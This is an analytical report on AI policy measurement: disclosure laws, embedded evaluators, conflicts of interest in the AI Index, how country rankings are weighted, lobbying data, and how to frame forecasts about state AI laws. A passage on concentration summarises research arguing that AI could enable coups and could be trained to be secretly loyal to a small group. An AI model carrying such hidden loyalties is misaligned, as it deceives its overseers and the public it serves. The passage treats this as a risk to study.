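Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, including the results of catastrophic risk assessments. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. Researchers could use these documents to track, for example, the share of frontier models that outsiders tested before release. But the reports don't have to include parameter counts or training compute, so they wouldn't fill those gaps in Epoch AI's data.

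Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Large developers send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries could provide information about unreleased models, which public counts usually miss. However, the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts both kinds of report from California's public records law. Officials can share the incident reports with legislators and other parts of government, but CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may have trade secrets removed.

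The public will instead get anonymized annual incident summaries, starting by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. These could support a yearly count of serious incidents. Without company names, readers could not calculate each developer's share or check whether some developers report more fully than others. An increase in the count could also reflect better reporting rather than more incidents.

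New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same date and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's figures could help check California's, but adding the two together would count some incidents twice, because the largest developers will have to report to both states.

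Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. It could in principle learn what outside researchers have to estimate. But Wan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires little disclosure to the public. The main exception is a summary of each model's training data, which they expect to raise scores in future editions of their index. The code of practice that many developers have signed encourages them to consider publishing more, but doesn't oblige them to. The Commission could improve public data without revealing any company's figures, for instance by publishing how many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers could then check Epoch AI's count against that total.

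### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations publish independently, within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

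Embedded evaluators can study things that public indicators hardly cover, such as unreleased models and how much AI speeds up a company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't recalculate the estimate, though it comes from people who saw the data.

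A single assessment also can't serve as an industry-wide indicator. For that, evaluators would have to ask every company the same question, such as how many unreleased models it has above a stated compute threshold, and publish the answers on a fixed schedule. METR now has access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could start with those two if both companies allowed it.

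## Who shapes the indicators and what they show about power

Anthropic has published the terms on which METR's staff work inside the company, so readers know what Anthropic can redact. Readers know less about the AI Index's dealings with companies. Stanford HAI, which relies on philanthropic support, calls the index "an independent initiative" but shows the index's supporting partners only as logos, without the amounts or conditions of their support.

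### Money, seats and data

An unofficial wiki about the AI Index lists its 2026 supporters as Google, OpenAI, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation, the data company Quid and the IT company Infosys. If the wiki is right, Google and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest counts of notable models in 2025, help fund the report that counts those models. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* records a $78,000 grant in September 2021.

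Stanford HAI lists 18 people on the 2026 steering committee, all of them also authors of the report. Five are listed with a company: Jack Clark (Anthropic, which Clark co-founded), James Manyika (Google), Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce) and Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs). All five also appear in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025). The members who joined in 2026 come from universities and the Brookings Institution, so companies now have a smaller share of the seats.

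The lists of contributors to each chapter show a little more about what committee members did than their seats do. Neither Clark nor Manyika is listed for the chapter that counts Anthropic's and Google's models. Shoham is, although AI21 Labs has also developed language models. None of the five is listed for the policy chapter. The lists wouldn't show a remark made in a committee meeting.

Companies also supply much of the data. LinkedIn and GitHub, both owned by Microsoft, provide figures on hiring and software projects. Quid provides investment totals, and McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, provides survey data on how many organizations have adopted it. Stanford HAI lets anyone download the data behind its charts, but recalculating LinkedIn's hiring rates or Quid's totals would require those companies' records. This dependence is probably a bigger practical problem than the funding,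 because a supplier can change a definition or stop supplying data.

There seems to be no public evidence that a supporter or committee member has changed a figure. Several findings in the 2026 edition are unwelcome to developers, including patchy reporting on safety benchmarks and a rise in documented AI incidents from 233 to 362. Supporters or committee members could also influence the choice of what to measure, which would be harder to detect. For example, the policy chapter counts witnesses at congressional hearings but not lobbying, though possibly only because nobody has had time to add it.

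The clearest conflict of interest concerns Stanford HAI itself. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the institute contributed to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The AI Index's timeline lists that report among the major policy events of 2025 without mentioning the institute's role. The report probably belongs there, since California passed SB 53 a few months later, but a one-line disclosure would have been easy to add. A published rule on who sees drafts before release would also let outsiders check the claim to independence.

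### How a country ranking is built

The producer's judgment matters most in a composite index, which combines many indicators into one score. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford's index of the same name, which ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators grouped into eight "pillars" such as the economy, education and infrastructure.

Models, dollars and laws have different units, so the tool first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

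scaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

It then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each pillar, and another of the pillars:

score = sum of (weight × scaled score) / sum of weights

Four senior members of the AI Index team each chose weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. They considered education and responsible AI important but gave them low weights because the data covered too few countries. The default weights therefore reflect data availability as well as importance.

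This invented example has one pillar and three indicators:

| Indicator | Range across all countries | Country A | Country B | A, scaled | B, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 0–50 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Private investment | $0–100 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | 40 | 20 |
| AI laws passed | 0–20 | 4 | 15 | 20 | 75 |

With equal weights, A is slightly ahead:

A = (60 + 40 + 20) / 3 = 40.0

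B = (20 + 20 + 75) / 3 = 38.3

If laws count double, B wins easily:

A = (60 + 40 + 2 × 20) / 4 = 35.0

B = (20 + 20 + 2 × 75) / 4 = 47.5

The leader changes once laws have about 1.09 times the weight of each of the other indicators. The real tool also counts AI laws passed, regardless of what the laws do.

The ranking of A and B can change even if nothing changes in either country. If a third country's investment doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion, the scaled investment scores of A and B halve, and with equal weights B now leads by 35.0 to 33.3. China's investment score has fallen in a similar way. Chinese private investment in AI grew by 60%, from $7.8 billion in 2023 to $12.4 billion in 2025, but American investment rose from $67 billion to $286 billion. If the lowest country is near zero, China's scaled score falls from about 12 to 4.

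In the tool's ranking for 2023, the United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17. The next eight countries, from the United Kingdom (27.21) to Singapore (18.15), were within about nine points of one another. Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in weights can reorder such close groups. When the scores are adjusted for population, Luxembourg ranks first and the United States third.

The next release, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), added data for 2024 and reduced the number of indicators. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* lists 23 indicators in seven pillars, while Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* still gives 42. AIgazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete* reports scores of 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China. The American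 lead therefore appears to have grown from 30 points to 42, but the new set of indicators may explain some of that growth.

A Chinese index shows the opposite trend. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, working with Peking University, puts the American lead at 22.0 points for 2023, 20.0 for 2024 and 18.0 for 2025. Its latest scores are 78.44 for the United States and 60.49 for China. The Chinese index has 41 indicators of its own, including patents per person and activity in open-source projects. A different mix of indicators could produce such a difference between indexes even if neither country's researchers favor their own side.

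### Checking a composite index

The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. Its main checks are:

- Define the concept first, and justify each indicator by it.
- Look for indicators that move together, because they count the same thing more than once. The Vibrancy Tool has six indicators for papers on responsible AI, one for each of six conferences.
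- Fill in missing data in more than one way, and see whether the ranking changes.
- Recalculate the scores with other scales, weights and methods of combination, leave out each indicator in turn, and publish the range of ranks for each country.
- Break the total down into its parts and compare it with other measures of the same thing.

The method of combining scores matters because an arithmetic average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so fast internet, for instance, can offset a lack of AI models. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalizes uneven results. In the example with equal weights, it widens A's narrow lead to a clear one, 36.3 to 31.1.

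Fattorini and colleagues cite the handbook, but their methodology section mentions sensitivity analysis only as a possible future feature, and only for missing data. The tool lets users change the weights, an option that Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* presents as unique among national AI indices. This helps analysts but does little for newspaper readers, who see only the default ranking. Both Indian articles led with India's third place.

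### Whom the rankings leave out

The Vibrancy Tool covers only 36 countries. Fattorini and colleagues report that the Government AI Readiness Index covers 193, the AI Preparedness Index 174 and the Global AI Index 83. To cover more countries, producers often have to rely on general statistics, such as public spending on research, that provide little information about AI.

Data on Africa is often missing. Stanford HAI's map of data centers has none for many African countries, and according to its *Policy and Governance* (2026), the models and reporting of several other regions are also less well documented. When a country lacks a figure, the Vibrancy Tool gives it the median of the other countries, so a government that publishes nothing can outscore one that reports a low number.

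Some indicators favor particular countries. The tool measures education by the number of AI study programs taught in English, and the United Kingdom ranks first on this measure. Five of the 42 indicators come from LinkedIn, so they cover only workers with a profile there.

Producers can reduce these problems by working with people in the regions they rank. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) names partner organizations in the Balkans, the Caribbean, Latin America and the Middle East, and a specialist reviewed the index's statistics. Local partners can find documents that an English-language search misses, but partners in different regions may apply the scoring rules differently.

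### How rankings change what governments do

Governments respond to rankings. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in 2015 that countries the US State Department graded each year on their efforts against human trafficking became more likely to make trafficking a crime. India's government set a goal of reaching the top 50 of the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, and the country rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

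In 2021 investigators from an outside law firm found that World Bank staff, under pressure from senior managers, had changed data in the 2018 edition of *Doing Business* so that China ranked 78th instead of 85th. The bank then ended the series. The pressure was linked to the Chinese government's complaints about its rank, so a producer of country rankings needs protection from the countries it ranks as well as from its funders.

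There is more evidence that people use AI rankings than that the rankings change what people do. Brookings researcher Turner Lee (2025) cites the AI Index in testimony to Congress, and Stanford HAI has briefed companies such as IBM and Wells Fargo on its findings. Neither example shows that anyone acted differently because of the Index. If governments did start competing on the Vibrancy Tool, they could gain points by splitting one AI law into five.

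### Witnesses in Congress

The AI Index's most direct data on political access come from its study of congressional hearings. Staff searched hearing titles and descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm", kept the hearings that were mainly about AI, and recorded each witness's employer. They found 425 witness appearances at 107 hearings since 2017. Stanford HAI gives the end date as January 30, 2025, but the year should probably be 2026, since the data include 102 witnesses for 2025.

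| Congress | Academia | Industry | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 26% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 35% | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 19% | 28% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 25% | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (from 2025) | 15% | 37% | 10% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, but "other", which includes think tanks and nonprofits, is larger by about one witness out of 102. The starting figure, from the 115th Congress, is also unreliable. That Congress's percentages fit a total of 23 witnesses, three of them from industry. If that was the total, one more industry witness in place of someone else would have raised industry's share from 13% to 17%. The later figures are based on more witnesses, and industry's share has clearly grown.

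A count of appearances can include the same person more than once. An analyst from the R Street Institute, for example, made three appearances by testifying at three House hearings on AI in three months. A witness's employer also doesn't reveal the witness's opinions. The study's categories put both R Street and Turner Lee under "other", although R Street wants Congress to limit state AI laws and Turner Lee, according to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025), criticized federal proposals that would give companies more leeway to experiment.

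Some witnesses fit two categories. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, classifies Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who has also founded companies, under both academia and industry. It labels William Saunders, who left OpenAI and testified as a critic, "Formerly Tech Industry". Most participants came from the technology industry, a much higher proportion than in the AI Index's figures for the same Congress. Both results can be right because the Senate study covers only one series of hearings.

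More importantly, appearing before a committee does not show that a witness influenced it. Committees sometimes invite witnesses to criticize them, and may ignore what they say. Legislators also learn about AI outside hearings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a meeting where members of Congress questioned a panel that included someone from a company. Congressional staff heard from industry leaders at Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In 2019 and 2020, Congress's own research service published 243 reports that mentioned AI, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

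A better test of influence would compare a witness's requests with the text of the final law. The text matching that linked several state bills to a template reportedly from Workday comes closer to this than counting witnesses does.

### Lobbying

Industry appears to have more access to policymakers in lobbying records than in lists of hearing witnesses. US law requires lobbyists and the organizations that employ them to report their income or spending every quarter, along with the issues they worked on. Public Citizen found in these reports that more than 3,400 people lobbied on AI in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022. Companies and business groups employed 85% of them. In the Congress that began in 2023, 27% of the witnesses at AI hearings came from industry.

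OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles the same reports, counted 648 organizations lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 a year earlier. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million.

These figures have the same weakness as counts of AI laws, because an organization that mentions AI once counts as much as OpenAI. The reports also don't divide spending by issue, so the roughly $24 million that Meta spent in 2024 covers everything it lobbied on. Lobbyists don't have to disclose which side they took. The figures also don't include campaign money, which can be much larger. Leading the Future, a political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments.

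Lobbying data are better than hearings for studying companies' access to policymakers, because companies decide for themselves how much to spend. But spending measures effort rather than success, and a company may spend heavily because it is losing.

### Concentration and political power

People who worry about political power disagree about whether concentration among AI developers is the main danger. Some think it threatens democratic control. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed the help of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replace those people would remove this check. A small group that controlled the best systems could also train them to be secretly loyal to it.

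Counts of notable models are a poor measure of this risk, which depends on how far the leader is ahead and who can use its unreleased models. The gap in months between the leader and its followers is more relevant, as are developers' shares of computing power. By available estimates, no developer used more than about a tenth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. That is somewhat reassuring about raw capacity, but it doesn't show what a company could do with a much better model that nobody else had. Lobbying and campaign spending are relevant to a slower version of the danger, in which companies gain power by shaping the rules.

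Others see an advantage in having few developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that governments can track large AI projects because they need huge numbers of chips from a handful of suppliers. It also warns that such controls could themselves concentrate power. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP had 12 developers in mid-2025, few enough for a regulator to know each one well. But a small number of developers makes oversight feasible without guaranteeing it, so evidence of accountability has to come from other measures, such as transparency scores, incident reports, outside tests and fines. The low transparency scores of 2025 suggest that the companies were not very accountable to the public, regardless of what regulators could see.

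A third group regards state control as the larger danger, since governments have police and armies. Some evidence for this comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

Data on public computing and spending are relevant to this view. Stanford HAI counts 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China by 2025, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America. But the count treats a small university machine and a huge one equally, and governments can also rent private capacity. The US government put about $20 billion into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, which equals around 7% of American private AI investment in 2025 alone. The Defense Department accounted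 for 73% of the $4.6 billion in contracts and similar agreements. These spending figures come from public records, which leave out classified work, and they include medical research grants, which are hardly a measure of state control.

The second and third views conflict. A government can inspect twelve companies more easily than 1,200, but it can also take control of them more easily. Whether that is a benefit or a threat depends largely on whether courts and legislatures can restrain the government, which none of the AI indicators measures. The V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg publishes country scores for judicial and legislative constraints on the executive. Reading them alongside the data on AI concentration would give a better idea of the danger than either set of figures alone.

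## Using the measures in forecasts

In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Donald Trump had warned them not to. Three weeks later, Babwah Brennen published a half-year count of state AI laws that was 10% lower than a year earlier. A January forecast that AI regulation would increase could therefore be counted as right or wrong, depending on which source is used to resolve it.

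Both reports may be right. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota held regular sessions in 2025 but not in 2026. NYU counted 121 AI laws by July 1, 2025, and 109 by the same date in 2026. If those four states passed more than 12 of the 121 laws, the other 46 passed more in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. The four probably did pass more than 12, because the AI Index counts 31 laws from them in 2025.

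### Writing a question that has one answer

Forecasters can avoid such disputes by agreeing in advance on the source, the edition, the date, what counts, and what happens if the method changes:

| | AI laws | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Vague question | Will AI regulation increase? | Will AI development become more concentrated? |
| Usable question | Will US states enact more than 159 AI laws in 2026? | Will four organizations account for more than half of the notable models released in 2026? |
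| Source and date | First published version of NYU's state technology policy report for 2026 | Epoch AI's database, downloaded on February 12, 2027 |
| What counts | Laws in NYU's AI category, without data center laws | Models marked notable; Google and Google DeepMind are one organization; a joint model counts once |
| Comparison | 159 laws in 2025 | 49 of 95 models in the copy from February 12, 2026 |
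| If the method changes | Replace 159 with NYU's recalculated figure for 2025; cancel if there is none | Cancel |
| If the source doesn't appear | Cancel on March 1, 2027 | Use the first copy available by March 31, 2027; otherwise cancel |

The 2024 summary from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics gives the number of AI laws as "more than 100," which couldn't have settled a question with a threshold of 105. The full report lists every bill, so question writers can tell people to count the bills if the summary is vague.

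The same NYU report also shows how to handle a change of method. It covered eight categories of technology law, two more than the year before, but its 163% growth rate is based only on the six categories in both reports. Including the two new categories would have inflated it.

Both usable questions are narrower than the vague ones. MultiState's count of laws that put duties on private developers and deployers would be more useful to someone who mainly wants to know whether AI companies will face more duties.

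### When the method decides the answer

A real case shows how a change of method can endanger a forecast. In May 2025, a forecaster might have been asked whether the next AI Index would report more than 27 national AI laws in the United States since 2016. The 2025 edition already had 27, and the Take It Down Act became law that month, so a probability of 99% would have seemed reasonable.

The 2026 edition used a new method and gave a total of 25, so the answer would have been no. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower scores are better:

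Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The forecaster who said 99% would have scored 0.98, almost the worst possible result. Someone who knew nothing about Congress and said 10% would have scored 0.01 because of a lucky guess about Stanford's methods.

A better question would have asked whether the 2026 edition showed more American laws for 2025 than for 2024, because both figures would then come from the same method. A rule cancelling the question if the method changed would also have worked, because Stanford HAI announced the change.

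### Forecasting the 2026 total

NYU's half-year count allows two simple forecasts of how many AI laws states will enact in 2026. One scales up the 109 laws by the growth in the second half of 2025:

109 × 159 / 121 ≈ 143

The other adds the number of laws that states enacted in the second half of 2025:

109 + (159 − 121) = 147

The two results are close mainly because the first halves of the two years were similar, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

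Scaling also has a bias. The regular sessions of the four absent states had ended by July 2025, so nearly all their laws fall in the first-half figure. This makes the second half look less important than it is for the other states. NYU's summary doesn't give a figure for the four, but the AI Index's 31 laws can serve as a rough substitute:

109 × (159 − 31) / (121 − 31) ≈ 155

Adding avoids this problem, so 147 is a better starting point than 143.

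The next step is to estimate the error. If laws pass independently of one another, a half-year total of 38 has a standard deviation of about √38, or 6.2. The difference between two such totals has a standard deviation of √(38 + 38), or 8.7. The 90% range is therefore about 14 laws either way, or 133 to 161, and the chance of more than 159 laws is about 8%.

But this range is too narrow. Laws don't pass independently, since a governor can sign a dozen in an afternoon, and one earlier year can't show how much the second half usually varies. Doubling the standard deviation roughly allows for this, which widens the range to 118–176 and raises the chance of more than 159 laws to about 24%. Half-year counts from several earlier years, especially even-numbered years, would be a much better guide.

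### What happened after July

California matters most for the second half of the year because its governor signs many bills in the autumn. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) reports that the state's legislature considered 48 AI bills in 2025. The AI Index lists 20 AI laws for California. If most of them passed after July 1 and NYU's list is similar, the state supplied up to half of the 38 laws that NYU counted in the second half.

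Governor Gavin Newsom's deadline to sign bills in 2026 was September 30, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), announced that day, describes 13 new measures, but a tracker might not count all of them as AI laws. One stops employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline someone, while another bans workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms and a third requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers.

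Other late additions are possible. Newsom left open the possibility of a special session on AI, and in October, Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reported on a new law in New York.

Federal pressure could instead discourage states from passing AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order threatened the broadband funding of states with "onerous" AI laws. Babwah Brennen found that states with new AI laws by July had an average of $742 million of this funding, compared with $921 million for the rest. That might suggest states with more funding at risk held back.

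However, averages like these depend heavily on a few large states. Moving California to the group with new laws changes them to $780 million and $874 million. (Babwah Brennen's article reverses these figures, but only this order fits the earlier averages.) Texas has the largest allocation of any state and held no regular session, so much of the remaining gap may be unrelated to Trump's order. Party control doesn't explain much either, since 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted AI laws, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

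The number of states was easier to forecast than the number of laws. Twenty-nine states had enacted AI laws by July 1, and ten of the other 21 were still in session. Without special sessions, the total could reach at most 39, compared with 46 in 2025.

The latest count of enacted bills is much higher than any of these forecasts. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026), a November 25 review on a personal blog, cites NCSL for 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted. The number enacted is nearly twice the forecast of 147, but NCSL's count can't settle a question about NYU's. About 18% of NCSL's bills had passed, compared with 12% of MultiState's in 2025, possibly because NCSL includes more minor measures.

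Still, in mid-2025 NCSL's figure of more than 100 laws was close to NYU's 121, so a long-standing difference in definitions doesn't easily explain the gap. NCSL may have broadened its definition, or states may have had an unusually busy year. A forecaster could reasonably raise the chance of more than 159 laws from about a quarter to at least a third. NYU's annual report, which comes out each December, will settle the question.

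### Forecasts that experts have made

NYU's researchers make predictions about state technology laws every year, with mixed results. They expected legal challenges to make states cautious in 2024, but states passed many more technology laws than before. They then predicted that states would keep pursuing AI legislation aggressively in 2025, and NYU's count of AI laws rose by almost half.

Babwah Brennen and colleagues warned that shorter sessions and the midterm elections might slow legislators down in 2026. The half-year count fell, which fits this warning, but the absence of four legislatures may explain the whole drop. Their report also predicted that companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, would be the most active area. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on these chatbots and had enacted 14 by July, so this prediction did well.

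Another prediction was that the divide between Republican and Democratic states on technology policy would deepen. By July, Babwah Brennen saw more agreement between them on AI, since eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control had passed chatbot laws. But the share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties had hardly changed, from 32% in 2025 to 31%. The chatbot laws suggest the prediction was wrong, while the sponsorship figures are inconclusive. None of these predictions came with a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

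In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning gave a 90% range of 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. It is too early to judge the forecast, and developers' secrecy about compute could make it hard to judge even after 2028. A forecasting question based on it should specify whose compute estimates count and how to treat models without an estimate.

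The compute forecast published with *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that a leading AI company would control 15–20% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's estimates put OpenAI at about 10% at the end of 2025, or about 9% with the higher estimate of the world total. Such a difference can easily decide whether a two-year-old forecast is judged correct, so a question about compute shares needs to specify how to measure the world total as well as the company's capacity.

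### Late data and revisions

NYU publishes its report in December. The 2025 edition says the Trump administration had considered, but not issued, a federal order against state AI laws. Trump signed such an order on December 11, so the researchers had apparently finished writing by then. Their total of 159 may therefore miss laws that governors signed late in December. The AI Index comes out in spring, which gives its staff time to find late laws, but forecasters have to wait months for its count.

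Sources also keep citing old figures after a revision. In April 2026, the Institute for Family Studies (2026) still cited 136 laws out of 1,136 bills for 2025, although MultiState had already raised these figures to 144 and 1,208. A question that asked for "MultiState's 2025 total" without giving a date for the figure would have had two defensible answers.

The share of bills that became law was 12% in both versions. Shares are often steadier than counts because additions affect both the numerator and the denominator. They also suit forecasts about models, since Epoch AI's count of models for 2024 rose by 61% in eleven months. A forecast of a share still needs a precise date, because late additions can come mostly from one group of developers and change the share.

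A measure can also change because people start using different words. Trump ordered US diplomats to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Newsom responded by ordering California's agencies to keep the older term. If federal agencies adopted Trump's term, the AI Index's count of federal regulations could fall even if the agencies still regulated the same things. A forecasting question that relies on a keyword search should therefore specify whether new synonyms count.

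### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them as targets. The idea, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any measure that people have a reason to influence.

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick model had ranked second on the Arena leaderboard. Voters had seen an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. A forecast that Meta would soon have a top-three model would have come true on the leaderboard, even though customers couldn't download the model that earned the rank. Forecasters can make this less likely by counting only publicly released models and waiting a few weeks before settling the question.

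Governments can do the same with country rankings. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking judged India by conditions in Mumbai and Delhi, so reforms in those two cities could improve the whole country's rank.

There seems to be no documented case of legislators passing AI laws just to raise a count, but political pressure can change what a count means. Trump's order said that the federal government should not override state laws on child safety or data center infrastructure. Babwah Brennen reports that state legislators then shifted toward those subjects, while broad laws against algorithmic discrimination almost disappeared from the agenda. Colorado scaled back its own law. If states moved from stricter laws to ones that the federal government was less likely to challenge, a forecast of the total number of laws could be accurate and still miss the main effect of federal pressure.
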